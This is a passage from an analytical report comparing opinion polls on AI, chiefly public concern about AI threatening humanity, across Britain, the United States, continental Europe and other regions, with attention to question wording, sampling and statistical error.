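Censuswide probably didn't just happen to survey a much calmer group of people than YouGov did, because the two firms got fairly similar answers when they asked about control. In YouGov's December polling, 72% would not trust AI to act on their behalf unless they approved each action. In Censuswide's poll, 34% would give AI agents no control and another 27% would only let them prepare actions for a person to approve, a total of 61%. The firms' results differ by 11 points on control and by 56 points on the threat to humanity.

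### What each kind of question measures

In its December question, YouGov named AI as a possible danger to humanity and asked respondents how concerned they were, so they did not have to think of the danger themselves. The wording also makes it easy to express concern, since "could" covers anything that isn't impossible, "eventually" sets no date, and something can threaten humanity without killing everyone.

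*Choice from a list* makes people weigh dangers against each other. In Censuswide's poll, the threat to humanity probably appeared alongside more personal worries, such as getting into legal trouble by using AI, which concerned 14%. People who are only mildly worried about humanity have less reason to choose it, and they made up 45 of the 75 percentage points in YouGov's result. A share of 19% would be impressive if each person could choose only one worry, but much less so if they could choose as many as they liked.

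A question that allows only one choice is stricter still. YouGov's *From the following list, which do you consider to be the biggest* (2026), a daily question from 14 October, asks people to pick the biggest "threat to the UK". Someone who is very worried about AI but slightly more worried about Russia adds nothing to AI's share, so that share could be tiny even if concern about AI were widespread.

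The result of a ranking question also depends on the other options. A week earlier, IBTimes UK's *£10bn 'Britannia Shield' Unveiled* (2026) reported that 46% of adults in Great Britain saw Russia as the biggest threat to the UK. That YouGov question offered only countries, so nobody could choose AI. Asking about a threat "to the UK" probably also makes people think of hostile states before dangers that would affect every country equally.

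Rethink Priorities' question relied on *unprompted recall*, so respondents had to think of AI themselves and then decide that it was among the three most likely causes of extinction. Someone who is vaguely uneasy about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to end humanity would be counted in YouGov's 75% but not in Rethink Priorities' 9%, without contradicting themselves.

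The starting point also matters in open questions. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction and counted how many people mentioned AI, while YouGov's interviewer asked about AI and counted how many mentioned catastrophe. It isn't surprising that YouGov's figure was higher, since its question had already mentioned AI. Its category was also broader because it included military uses of AI.

Even two open questions about AI can produce very different answers. In May 2026, YouGov used the same interviewing tool to ask what impact people saw AI having "on the UK in the next 10 years". The answers centred on jobs and misinformation, and YouGov did not list extinction among the themes. The interview followed a question about taxing work done by AI, which must have put jobs in people's minds. People who think of extinction as a distant danger may also have left it out because the question covered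 only ten years.

### The worries behind broad statements of concern

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an Opinium survey of 2,000 people aged 16 and over across the UK, carried out from 16 to 22 April 2026. Opinium asked "How worried, if at all, are you" about "the economic impact of job losses caused by AI". In response, 28% said they were very worried, 41% somewhat worried and 20% not very or not at all worried.

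These figures are close to the 29%, 45% and 20% that YouGov recorded for a threat to humanity. The likelier explanation seems to be that many people have a general unease about AI and report it at roughly the same strength whichever danger a pollster names, but Britons may really be about as worried about the end of humanity as about unemployment.

The finding that one in five people expect civil unrest came from a different format, in which King's College London asked people which of three statements was closest to their view. The most dramatic, "AI will eliminate jobs so fast it will cause civil unrest", was chosen by 22%. Another 31% expected job losses too slow to cause unrest, 16% expected new jobs to appear fast enough for society to adapt, and 31% didn't know. Among people who gave a view, about a third chose the statement predicting unrest. A question about whether AI "could" cause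 unrest would surely have produced a much higher figure.

In the same survey, 41% agreed with the statement "I am afraid of AI", while 28% disagreed and 28% neither agreed nor disagreed. Considerably fewer people were afraid of AI in April than had been concerned in December that it could threaten humanity. "Afraid" is a stronger word than "somewhat concerned", and King's College London also gave undecided people a middle option.

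People also worry less when a question concerns their own lives. King's College London found that 69% of workers were worried about the economic impact of job losses, but only 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job. Many respondents may similarly treat human extinction as a problem for society, even though it would include them, and so report more worry than they feel for themselves.

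The best British evidence on what lies behind the 75% comes from *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), which uses a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults conducted in the same month, December 2025, for the research group Diffusion. After weighting, the sample was equivalent to 2,774 people. The survey found that 69% were concerned about the future of AI and 19% were excited. Of those concerned, 55% described themselves as "much more" concerned, which is about 38% of all adults.

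Stone also asked about fourteen specific risks. Deepfakes worried people most, with 51% extremely concerned and another 26% very concerned. At least a third were extremely concerned about privacy, children's safety and nuclear risk. On a more general question, 74% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs.

Diffusion's *UK Compass*, the web version of the report, compares how worried people were about each risk with how likely they thought it was. People rated loss of privacy, the replacement of low-paid jobs and the manipulation of financial markets high on both counts. Biological weapons and AI control of nuclear weapons caused a lot of concern, but people thought them less likely. Of the risks Diffusion mentions in the comparison, these two are the closest to extreme AI risk. Much of the concern YouGov recorded that month may therefore have been about an outcome people did not really expect.

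Stone's report opens with the claim that the British public "has already made up its mind on AI". Bobby Duffy, director of the Policy Institute at King's College London, drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the April survey, saying that many people did not yet have firm views. Duffy's reading fits the evidence on extreme risk better, because well-considered opinions shouldn't vary so much with the format of a question.

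Stone's case is stronger on regulation. Asked to choose between stronger laws and voluntary industry guidelines, 85% chose stronger laws. King's College London asked about close regulation even if it slowed development, and 66% were in favour. Both pollsters found a large majority, though its size changed with the wording.

### Whether prompted questions create concern

One objection to the 75% is that naming the danger may have produced much of it. A YouGov poll of 1,000 US citizens in April 2023 supports this. YouGov first asked how concerned they were about the end of the human race, without mentioning a cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then named nine possible causes, 66% were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons as a cause, and 46% about AI.

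Anyone concerned that nuclear weapons will end the human race should also be concerned about the human race ending, so the figure for nuclear weapons should be no higher than the 43% for human extinction in general. It was 23 points higher, far more than chance could explain, while the 3-point gap for AI could be due to chance. In the same poll, 25% were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so some of the reported concern about AI is probably just as shallow.

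Stone's British data give the same impression. When Diffusion combined the top three levels of concern, it found a majority concerned about each of the fourteen risks, so the combined measure is not much use for identifying which ones people are really worried about.

But the objection can be overstated, because leading questions apparently made little difference to an earlier American poll. In that poll, YouGov asked about AI overtaking human intelligence and mentioned "profound risks to society and humanity" before asking about extinction. The American test, a response to complaints about that questionnaire, left out the question about intelligence and put the one about risks after the extinction questions. It also let people say that extinction by AI was impossible, which 10% did. Concern was 46% in both polls.

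People also do not simply agree with whatever a pollster puts to them. When King's College London asked about two forecasts on the same scale, 56% thought it likely that AI would eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, but only 25% thought it likely that AI would create nearly twice as many jobs as it eliminated. People may still agree too readily with gloomy statements about AI.

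Open questions also probably understate concern. Rethink Priorities compared its open question with a 2023 YouGov question that gave people a list. In YouGov's poll, 17% chose AI from the list, but only 9% named it in answer to the open question, while climate change rose from 38% to 58%. These figures understate the drop for AI, because most people chose about two causes from YouGov's list but wrote down three for Rethink Priorities. AI made up roughly 8.5% of the choices from the list (17 of about 200 choices per 100 people) but only 3% of the open answers (9 of about 300).

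Rethink Priorities suggests two explanations. People may not think of AI unprompted but find the danger plausible once they see it on a list. Or they may think of it but leave it out for fear of looking silly, in which case the open question misses people who were already worried. That fear has probably eased since 2024 because company leaders now discuss the danger openly, and for that reason alone the 9% is very likely out of date.

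The limit of three answers also hides some concern. Reform UK voters tended to be the most likely to name AI, which surprised the researchers because the party had not raised the issue in its manifesto. One possible reason is that these voters were much less likely to name climate change, which left them another answer to use. A Labour voter who was just as worried about AI might have used all three answers on other issues.

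The 75% is closer to an upper limit, because it counts everyone who expressed some concern after a pollster described the danger. Only people who thought of AI without prompting and ranked it among the most likely causes of extinction are included in the 9%, which makes it closer to a lower limit. The most useful figures for serious worry before September 2026 are the 29% who were very concerned in December and the 26% who raised catastrophic risk in April. Both are probably too high, since YouGov named the danger in December and interviewed volunteers in April. A reasonable guess is that no more than a quarter of Britons were seriously worried.

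### Comparisons that hold up

The question format affects AI's rank among possible causes of extinction much less than it affects AI's percentage. Nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics and cosmic events such as asteroid strikes all ranked above AI, both in YouGov's 2023 list and in Rethink Priorities' open question. Only the top two causes changed places. The gaps between causes are far less reliable than the ranking, since climate change led AI by 21 points in the list and by 49 points in the open question.

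Comparisons between dangers are also fairly reliable when the same people rate them on the same scale. Prompting may have raised every figure in Stone's survey, but it doesn't easily explain why deepfakes ranked above nuclear risk. Changes within a repeated poll are fairly reliable for a similar reason.

YouGov's December 2025 question is the closest British match for Quinnipiac's American one, and the two gave almost the same result. Comparing Quinnipiac's 73% with Censuswide's 19% instead could misleadingly suggest that Americans were nearly four times as worried as Britons.

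## Surveys comparing English-speaking countries with continental Europe

Several pollsters have asked the same questions in Britain, the United States and continental European countries, which makes their results much more comparable than those of national polls with different wordings. People in English-speaking countries were on average more negative about AI in general than continental Europeans, but the gap was much smaller on human extinction. After the warnings of September 2026, majorities in Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Spain and the United States saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That result comes from a single date, so it can't show whether the warnings raised concern in any of the six countries.

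### General negativity in 2025

In August 2025 YouGov asked people in Australia, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States whether the benefits of AI outweigh its risks. In a research paper for YouGov, English, Posthofen and colleagues compared the answers with polls that the firm ran in eleven countries in September and December 2025. One question in the later polls was whether AI was having a positive or negative impact on society. The net score in the table is the positive share minus the negative share.

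| Country | More benefits than risks | More risks than benefits | Net impact on society |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 36% | −23 |
| Australia | 25% | 33% | −10 |
| Britain | 28% | 31% | −23 |
| Canada | 28% | 31% | −2 |
| France | 31% | 27% | −13 |
| Germany | 35% | 24% | −5 |
| Italy | 36% | 22% | +3 |
| Denmark | 42% | 14% | not included |
| Spain | 49% | 18% | +20 |

The four English-speaking countries all leaned towards the risks of AI, and the five continental countries all leaned towards the benefits. But English and colleagues rightly describe Britain, Canada and France as split, because chance could explain their gaps of 3 or 4 points, though not the American gap of 11. The gap between two answers in the same poll has a standard error of √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*), where *a* and *b* are the two shares and *n* is the sample size. In a sample of 1,128, the number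 of Americans YouGov interviewed for its August polling, the gap between shares of 28% and 31% has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, or 5.8 with a design effect like Annenberg's.

France and Canada don't fit the language divide well. France's net score for society was lower than Australia's or Canada's, and the French were the most pessimistic of the eleven countries about economic growth, at −14. Britain scored −10 on that question, the United States −6 and Canada +7. Canada's score of −2 for society is close to the +2 that YouGov recorded in the Netherlands and the +1 in Poland. The English-speaking countries still average −14.5 for society, against about +4 for the seven continental ones, mostly because Britain and the United States scored so low and Spain and Romania so high.

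The difference between English-speaking countries and continental Europe is even less clear in surveys that ask about worry rather than benefits or effects. The Economics Observatory, citing the Pew Research Center's 2025 survey, reports that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, with other English-speaking countries close behind. But Pew also found Italians and Greeks about as concerned as Americans and Australians. In a YouGov survey of 17 markets, France had the highest share of people who said they felt concerned (27%), just ahead of the United States (26%) and Britain (25%).

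Italians were among the more concerned nationalities in Pew's survey and among the more favourable towards AI in YouGov's. These results are compatible because someone can feel uneasy about AI and still think it worth having. People in English-speaking countries seem to judge AI's effects more harshly on average than continental Europeans do, but the evidence that they worry more is weaker.

English and colleagues suggest that the pessimism of English-speaking countries may be an early warning for the European Union, since social changes have often reached continental Europe some years later. They don't offer polling evidence for this delay, and France was already more negative than Canada in 2025. But if they are right, a weak continental reaction in the autumn of 2026 could just mean that opinion there had not moved yet.

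### Undecided people and unworried people

A second nine-country survey, by the pollster Mandate, shows a similar divide. It covered nearly 14,000 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and seven continental countries. According to Social Europe, an online magazine, 50% of Americans and 46% of Britons said that AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The article gives no interview dates, so it is unclear whether the survey took place before or after the September warnings.

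If Mandate interviewed about 1,550 people in each country, chance could explain a difference between two countries of up to about 4.5 points after weighting. The true American and British figures may therefore be the same. The gap of 11 points or more between either country and the continent is much too large to be due to chance.

In five of the seven countries, more than four in ten people gave a neutral answer or said "don't know" about AI's merits: 45% in Hungary and Italy, 44% in France, 43% in Poland and 41% in Germany. The continental figure of 35% therefore doesn't mean that the other 65% were content. Social Europe concludes that the real contrast is between publics that have formed a view of AI and publics that have not.

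The whole 15-point gap between Americans and continental Europeans could come from the larger share of Europeans who are neutral or undecided. If 35% of continental Europeans were negative, 43% neutral or undecided, and 22% positive, about 61% of those who took a side would be negative. If about a fifth of Americans were neutral or undecided, the 50% who saw harm would make up about the same share of those who took a side. This rough calculation is only an illustration, because the true share of undecided Americans may be higher or lower than a fifth.

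The combined category also includes both people who may have concluded that AI does as much good as harm and people who say "don't know", who may never have thought about it and whose first opinion could be positive or negative. In Britain, the undecided accounted for only a minority of the recent rise in negative answers.

Mandate's question was also about harm that AI is already doing. Someone who sees no harm so far, or has no opinion about it, could still fear that a future system will escape human control. Being undecided about AI's present effects is therefore very weak evidence that someone is unworried about extinction.

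### Jobs and regulation

Surveys of European opinion on AI have often focused on work. In spring 2026, the European Commission surveyed 18 member states and found that fear of losing work to AI was highest among younger, poorer and less educated people (Stan, 2026, *Most Americans under 30 are now more worried than excited about AI*). About 54% of respondents used AI in some form.

Stan, who writes for the technology site The Next Web, compares the Commission's result with Pew's finding that 55% of Americans under 30 were more concerned than excited about AI, and argues that the European picture is the same. The comparison only partly supports that, because the Commission's result, as Stan reports it, shows which Europeans were most afraid of losing work but not how many were afraid. Two countries can have the same age pattern even if fear is twice as common in one of them.

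Pew found that the share of American adults who are more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52%. The Commission's survey is a single reading, so it can't show a rise, and it was not about extreme AI risk. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026), published nine days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, reports a 37-country Pew survey that was not about extreme AI risk either.

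Support for regulation may be another proxy for fear, and it is high in English-speaking countries. English and colleagues report that 78% of Britons, 76% of Australians and 71% of Americans wanted effective regulation even if it slowed AI down, compared with 59% of Germans and 55% of Romanians. Sacchi and Buzzelli (2026), in *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*, found a similar pattern in an 11-country survey from spring 2024, with support for an independent authority to regulate generative AI ranging from around 60% in Italy to more than 80% in the United Kingdom.

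Support for regulation is a poor guide to fear of AI. Spain was the country most positive about AI in YouGov's polls, yet 73% of Spaniards put regulation ahead of free development, a larger share than in the United States. People may want rules for a technology because they expect to use it a lot. In Sacchi and Buzzelli's survey, demand for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when people read that AI would create new jobs as well as eliminate existing ones, which suggests that many respondents were thinking of their livelihoods rather than human survival.

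### Questions about extinction and loss of control

In its nine-country survey in August 2025, YouGov asked people which things were "most likely to cause human extinction" and let them choose up to three from a list, the same format as its British series. On average across the nine countries, 61% chose nuclear war, 40% climate change and 30% a pandemic. Robots and AI came to 13%, compared with 14% for the bees dying out. Mandate's survey, as Social Europe reports it, has no result on human extinction or loss of control.

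English and colleagues conclude that these publics "seem unlikely" to consider AI a threat to their existence. This conclusion is too strong, because a choice of three causes only shows how people rank dangers against each other. The result does show that, a year before the warnings, AI was not one of the first dangers most people thought of when they considered extinction.

The paper gives the AI figure only as an average, so it doesn't show whether English-speaking publics chose AI more often. Americans chose nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%) and a pandemic (26%) less often than the nine-country average, by 4 to 6 points each. They must have made fewer choices or picked other causes more often, possibly including AI.

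In September 2026, Public First polled people in the United States, Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain for *Politico*. The Azerbaijani news site Vesti.az published the ranges on 23 September in *Большинство жителей шести стран увидели в ИИ угрозу человечеству*. In each country, between 55% and 65% called the risk of AI destroying humanity almost certain, significant or moderate, while between 22% and 33% thought it very low or non-existent.

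Loupia (2026) reports a French figure of 62.3% in *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité par l'IA*, an article for the technology site Clubic, and adds that only Germans and Spaniards were clearly less likely to see such a risk. Britain and Canada must therefore have been close to the French level or above it. The American figure was 63%, so Britain or Canada may have been at the top of the range, though a lead of two points would be well within chance.

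On the same question, which measures perceived risk rather than general dislike, Britain is at about the same level as the United States after the warnings. France is grouped with the English-speaking countries for the second time, so a simple division by language does not describe these answers well.

The American total was ordinary for the group, but more of it came from people who chose "almost certain". Anadolu Agency reported that 17% of Americans gave that answer, while Vesti.az gives an average of 12% for the six countries. If that is a simple average, the other five countries averaged about 11%. The share choosing "moderate" was about 26% both in the United States and on average. Some Americans probably chose "almost certain" to express alarm, so the difference may reflect how people talk about the danger as much as how likely they think it is.

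A majority can rate the risk of AI destroying humanity as "at least moderate" without most people expecting it to happen. When Rethink Priorities asked Americans in earlier research how likely extinction from AI was by 2100, the median estimate was around 15% and the most common answer was about 1%. Someone who puts the chance at 15% could reasonably call the risk moderate, or even significant.

The September 2026 poll and the 2025 surveys together suggest that people's general attitudes to AI are a poor guide to how much extreme risk they see in it. In August 2025, Americans were twice as likely as Spaniards to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits (36% against 18%). In September 2026, at least 55% of Spaniards saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, no more than about 8 points below the American figure. Spanish opinion may have become more negative in the thirteen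 months between the two polls, but it would have had to change a great deal to become as negative as American opinion was in 2025.

Translation makes the smaller gaps between countries less certain. Americans, Britons and most Canadians could answer in the same words, but the French, German and Spanish versions needed equivalents for "significant" and "moderate". A slightly stronger word for "moderate" would discourage some people from choosing it, which could explain part of the lower German and Spanish figures. Translation is very unlikely to explain why all six countries had majorities of similar size.

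Opinion in the six countries differed even less on what to do. Between 45.1% and 50.8% of people in each country said that AI had gone far enough and that development should slow down, while between 30.6% and 39.8% preferred more powerful models for their benefits. Support for slowing down varied by less than 6 points, so chance may explain much of the difference.

In June 2026, Public First had also surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries about AI, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany and the United States. GZERO Media (2026) reported that loss of human control was among the most common fears. Some people were evidently worried about AI escaping control before Coxon resigned, though they may also have been thinking of milder problems, such as companies letting software make decisions about loans or medical care.

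### Germany

Germany has the most polling since the warnings. In a Forsa poll for the broadcasters RTL and ntv a week after Coxon's resignation, a large majority of Germans saw the possible misuse of AI as a danger to democracy (FinanzNachrichten.de, *Umfrage*, 2026). The poll adds little on extreme risk, because misuse by people is a different danger from AI escaping control.

On 19 September the Protestant news agency epd reported a large majority for slowing AI development, in *Große Mehrheit für Pause in der KI-Entwicklung* (2026). The headline uses the word "pause", a stronger demand than the slowdown in the article. In Public First's poll, support for slowing down was no higher than 50.8% in any country, including Germany. The most likely reason for the difference is that Public First made people choose between a slowdown and the benefits of more powerful models, while the poll epd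 reported measured support for a demand already in the news.

The most direct German evidence is *Deutsche wünschen sich mehr KI-Sicherheit* (2026), which the country's digital industry association, Bitkom, published on 10 November, two months after the warnings. It reports that nearly half of Germans feared AI could wipe out humanity. That is lower than the 55% or more who had seen at least a moderate risk in September, but Bitkom's wording was stronger, so the difference does not show that fear had faded.

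In the same survey, 92% wanted an emergency off-switch for every AI system, though this figure is not very striking because few people have a reason to oppose one. Most Germans still saw AI as more of an opportunity than a risk, even though nearly half feared extinction. A researcher who had asked only about opportunities and risks would have missed that fear.

These surveys don't show whether German concern about extreme AI risk rose. YouGov's German results from 2025 cover benefits, risks and social impact, and the polls from September and November 2026 used different questions from the 2025 survey and from each other. Concern was widespread in the autumn of 2026, but it may have been just as widespread in the spring.

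### France, Spain and Canada

The French result of 62.3% has the same weakness. France was already one of the more pessimistic countries about society and the economy in 2025, so high perceived risk in September 2026 may not be a reaction to the warnings. No survey measured whether it rose that month.

Belief in a risk of destruction from AI may have risen recently in Spain, but any rise is unmeasured. The Spanish public's favourable view of AI is weak evidence that the belief is new, because the German results show that a favourable view and a fear of extinction can be common in the same country at the same time.

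Canadians' general attitudes to AI are less clear. In late 2025, YouGov found Canadians close to neutral about AI's effect on society and mildly optimistic about its effect on the economy. By June 2026, GZERO Media reported, Canada and the United States were the most negative of the 15 countries in Public First's survey. Canadian opinion may have worsened in those months, but the two firms asked different questions and compared Canada with different countries. Neither result concerns extinction. The September poll found that Canadians perceive about as much risk as the French and Americans do, but there is no earlier result to compare it with.

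### Australia, the Netherlands and Ireland

Public First did not include these three countries in its September poll, and the surveys that did cover them were done before the warnings. There is therefore no polling on whether concern about extreme risk has risen there since.

Australia is the most likely of the three to resemble the United States. In August 2025, English and colleagues found that, of the countries surveyed, only in Australia and the United States did the public clearly think AI's risks outweighed its benefits. Australian support for regulation was almost as high as British support. But Australians were less than half as negative as Britons and Americans about AI's effect on society. The paper gives no separate Australian figure for the August question about extinction.

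The Dutch were neutral about AI's effect on society (+2) and fairly hopeful about the economy (+10). YouGov also found that majorities of 55% to 73% in seven EU countries, including the Netherlands, favoured putting regulation ahead of AI development. Rethink Priorities noted that, before its own British survey in 2024, a Dutch non-profit called the Existential Risk Observatory had asked Dutch and American respondents an open question about threats to human existence. Repeating that question would show how far Dutch awareness has changed, but the earlier survey is too old to isolate the effect of September 2026.

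Ireland would be an especially informative case because it is both English-speaking and in the EU. If the Irish answered like the British, a shared language and shared news media would look more important than European regulation or geography. In a survey for Google, Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 1,000 Irish adults online between 22 September and 10 October 2025, along with similar samples in 20 other countries, including Britain, France and Germany. A repeat with the same Irish sample size could detect a change of at least about 4.4 percentage points on an evenly divided question, or 5.7 after weighting. It could show a change in concern about extreme AI risk only if Ipsos asked about that risk both times.

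YouGov is in the best position to measure the change across both groups of countries. In August 2025 it asked its extinction question in nine of them, giving respondents the same list and letting them choose up to three answers. If it asked the question again, a rise in the share choosing AI from 13% to 17% in a country with 1,000 respondents per poll would be just about statistically significant after weighting. But the two polls would be more than a year apart.

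## Surveys covering Asia, Africa and Latin America

Public First's September poll covered only Western countries, so it can't show whether people elsewhere see a risk that AI will destroy humanity. The widest international surveys of 2025 and 2026 mostly asked milder questions, such as how people feel about AI in daily life or how they expect it to affect society. In most of Asia and Africa, people were less worried than in the West. Latin Americans were about as worried as Westerners in Pew's surveys, but Brazilians and Mexicans looked much more hopeful in other surveys.

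### Concern about AI in daily life

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a Pew Research Center report on 25 countries, gives the most detailed country figures. Pew surveyed 28,333 adults outside the United States between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and 5,023 Americans in June. It interviewed people in person in the three Latin American countries (Argentina, Brazil and Mexico), the three African ones (Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa), India, Indonesia, Israel and Turkey, and by phone in Japan, South Korea, Canada and the European countries. It drew its Australian and American respondents from probability-based panels.

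Pew asked people whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. It also asked how much they had heard about AI. The table lists the 12 countries outside the West, with the United States and Britain for comparison.

| Country | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Had heard nothing about AI |
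|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% | 5% |
| Brazil | 48% | 37% | 10% | 30% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% | 10% |
| Argentina | 39% | 41% | 13% | 28% |
| Mexico | 35% | 47% | 13% | 27% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 49% | 14% | 43% |
| Kenya | 31% | 43% | 17% | 49% |
| South Africa | 30% | 42% | 18% | 34% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% | 11% |
| Turkey | 26% | 35% | 19% | 25% |
| Nigeria | 24% | 36% | 20% | 32% |
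| Israel | 21% | 34% | 29% | 18% |
| India | 19% | 39% | 16% | 35% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% | 21% |

Pew interviewed about 1,180 people per country outside the United States, so after weighting, chance could explain most differences between countries of less than about 5 points. The threshold is probably higher where interviewers went door to door, because they visited a limited number of neighbourhoods and neighbours tend to give similar answers. Brazilians may well have been as concerned as Americans, Italians (50%) and Australians (49%).

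In the three Latin American countries surveyed, an average of 41% of people were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 40% in the 13 countries in Europe, North America and Australia, and 25% in the nine in Asia, Africa and the Middle East. But the regions overlap a good deal. Indonesians and Kenyans were about as concerned as Swedes (31%) and Germans (29%).

Pew surveyed 37 countries in 2026, and Lippert reported that concern about AI was growing in some places and was especially widespread in high-income countries. The Russian news site APN (2026) reported in *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* that 53% of respondents in Australia, 52% in both the United States and Brazil, and 50% in Canada were more concerned than excited. It also reported that excited people outnumbered concerned people in Ghana, Nigeria, Israel, South Korea and Bangladesh.

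In Bangladesh, only 10% of people were mainly excited about AI, and even fewer were mainly concerned. At least four in five chose the middle answer or gave none, so it would be misleading to call the country optimistic about AI.

Brazil's rise from 48% to 52% could be due to chance. In Nigeria, the share who were mainly excited rose from 20% to 25%, slightly more than chance would normally produce, though perhaps within the range of chance for door-to-door interviews. Where Pew found growing concern, the growth came from young people, and APN names Brazil and Japan among the countries where this was most noticeable. In the United States, too, young adults had turned against AI faster than other age groups.

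Pew published these results nine days after Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which is too little time to survey 37 countries, some of them presumably door to door, and analyse the answers. Whatever was making young Brazilians and young Japanese more concerned therefore began before the September warnings.

### Feelings, hopes and priorities

Gallup's study with Microsoft is part of its 2026 World Poll, which will cover more than 140 countries. Gallup released results for the first 37 on 22 September. Lau and Nugroho's *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* reports that Gallup tested its questions in late 2025 on 48 people in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. One draft question asked whether AI made people feel more hopeful or more worried about the future, and several participants objected to having to choose. One participant in India felt "70% hopeful and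 30% worried". Gallup therefore asks about feelings in separate yes-or-no questions, so the same person can report being both happy and worried.

In 34 of the 37 countries polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). In 25 countries, most adults who had heard of AI expected it to improve their daily lives, and in 18, most expected it to be good for their country. Negative feelings were more common in the United States, Egypt and the Palestinian territories (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*, 404 Media).

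*AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), Gallup's account of the results, describes high levels of worry in Western countries. Diego-Rosell told Gault in an interview that the Netherlands, Canada, the United Kingdom, New Zealand, Ireland and Malta ranked near the top for worry. Diego-Rosell, who had not yet seen results for Germany or France, added that worry about AI "appears to be a uniquely Western phenomenon".

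None of those six countries is among the three where negative feelings prevailed. Britons were among the most worried people in the study, but more of them felt positive about AI than negative. This is possible because Gallup also asks about feelings other than worry.

Public First's June 2026 survey covered more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, or about 1,200 per country if the samples were equal. Six of the countries were Western: Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Poland and the United States. The other nine were Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Mexico, Nigeria, Singapore, South Africa and Vietnam. GZERO Media reported that Nigerians were the most likely to expect AI to make society better, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians. The five countries with the most negative views were all Western.

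Slightly more than a third of the people surveyed counted AI development among their main worries for the next five years, ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between countries. Even if half the people in the six Western countries ranked AI that high, nearly a quarter of people in the other nine must have done so. People in fairly optimistic countries evidently also see AI as one of the big issues of the coming years.

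AI is much less prominent when people describe their country's problems. *The World's Most Important Problem* (Gallup, February 2026) covered 107 countries and found that people most often named the economy, work, governance and safety. The results differ partly because Public First asked about the next five years, while Gallup asked about current problems. Public First also probably showed people a list that included AI.

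### Who answers, and what they have heard

In poorer countries, online surveys reach mostly educated city dwellers. This probably makes the public look more optimistic about AI than it is. Poushter and colleagues found that people who are online almost constantly were more likely than others to be mainly excited about AI, and that people with less education were generally more concerned.

Survey method can have a large effect on results, as in Mexico. Google's summary of its global survey, almost certainly the one Ipsos ran online in 21 countries in autumn 2025, reported that 69% of Mexicans were more excited than concerned about AI. Pew's figure earlier that year was 13%. The Google and Pew figures were 69% and 16% for India, and 33% and 10% for the United States.

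Much of that gap must come from Pew's middle answer, which Google's survey probably didn't offer, but not all of it. Even if every Mexican who told Pew "equally both" had chosen excitement instead, which is unlikely, the excited share would have been 63% of those who answered. That is still 6 points below Google's figure, slightly more than chance would explain. Some of the difference must come from the wording or from whom each pollster reached, unless Mexicans became far more enthusiastic within a few months.

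Face-to-face interviews avoid this problem but create another, since they include many people who know nothing about AI. In Kenya, 49% had heard nothing about it, yet 91% told Pew how its growing use made them feel. So at least 40% of Kenyan adults gave an opinion on AI despite having heard nothing about it before the interview. The same was true of at least 38% in Indonesia and 25% in Brazil. The minimum for India is only 9%, because about a quarter of Indians didn't say how they felt.

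Gallup asks people how they feel about AI only if they have heard of it. This makes the answers better informed, but in countries where awareness is low they describe only part of the population, probably the wealthier and more urban part. Measured worry in a country could also rise between surveys because the people who had newly heard of AI were more cautious.

Gault reports that a median of 43% of people in Gallup's 37 countries used AI daily. This is very unlikely to be a share of all adults, and probably describes a narrower group, such as people who already knew about AI or had tried it. Microsoft estimated that 27.5% of working-age people in developed countries and 15.4% in developing countries used generative AI at all in early 2026, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

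People also mean different things by "AI". In Gallup's test interviews, most participants thought of chatbots, and some South Africans called every AI tool "ChatGPT". An abstract definition confused participants more than it helped, so Gallup now names common uses and specific tools, and varies the tools from country to country. This makes the question easier to understand, but it is slightly different in each country. The British statistics office had a similar problem when it changed its examples of AI.

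Translation also makes survey results harder to interpret. In English, "concerned" can mean anything from mildly interested to seriously anxious, and a translator usually has to choose a stronger or weaker word. Pollsters in countries such as India and Nigeria normally interview in several languages, so even a single national figure combines answers to several versions of the question.

Survey researchers have long found that people in some countries, including Japan, tend to choose the middle of a scale, while people in others, including much of Latin America, favour the ends. In Pew's survey, 61% of South Koreans chose the middle answer, the largest share in any of the 25 countries.

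Leaving out the middle answers roughly corrects for this habit. Among people who were either mainly concerned or mainly excited, 83% in both Brazil and the United States were concerned, compared with 64% in Japan, 63% in Germany, 54% in India and 42% in South Korea. The order of these countries hardly changes, so differences in how people use a scale don't fully explain the gaps between them. A preference for strong answers doesn't explain Brazil's result either, because it should also have raised the share who were mainly excited, which was only 10% of all Brazilian respondents.

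Gallup's yes-or-no questions can be biased in a different way, because people in some countries are more likely to say yes to whatever an interviewer asks. This would raise both positive and negative reported feelings, so the balance between them is more trustworthy than a ranking of countries by worry alone, which is the basis for the claim that worry is Western.

### Brazil, Egypt, Japan and South Korea

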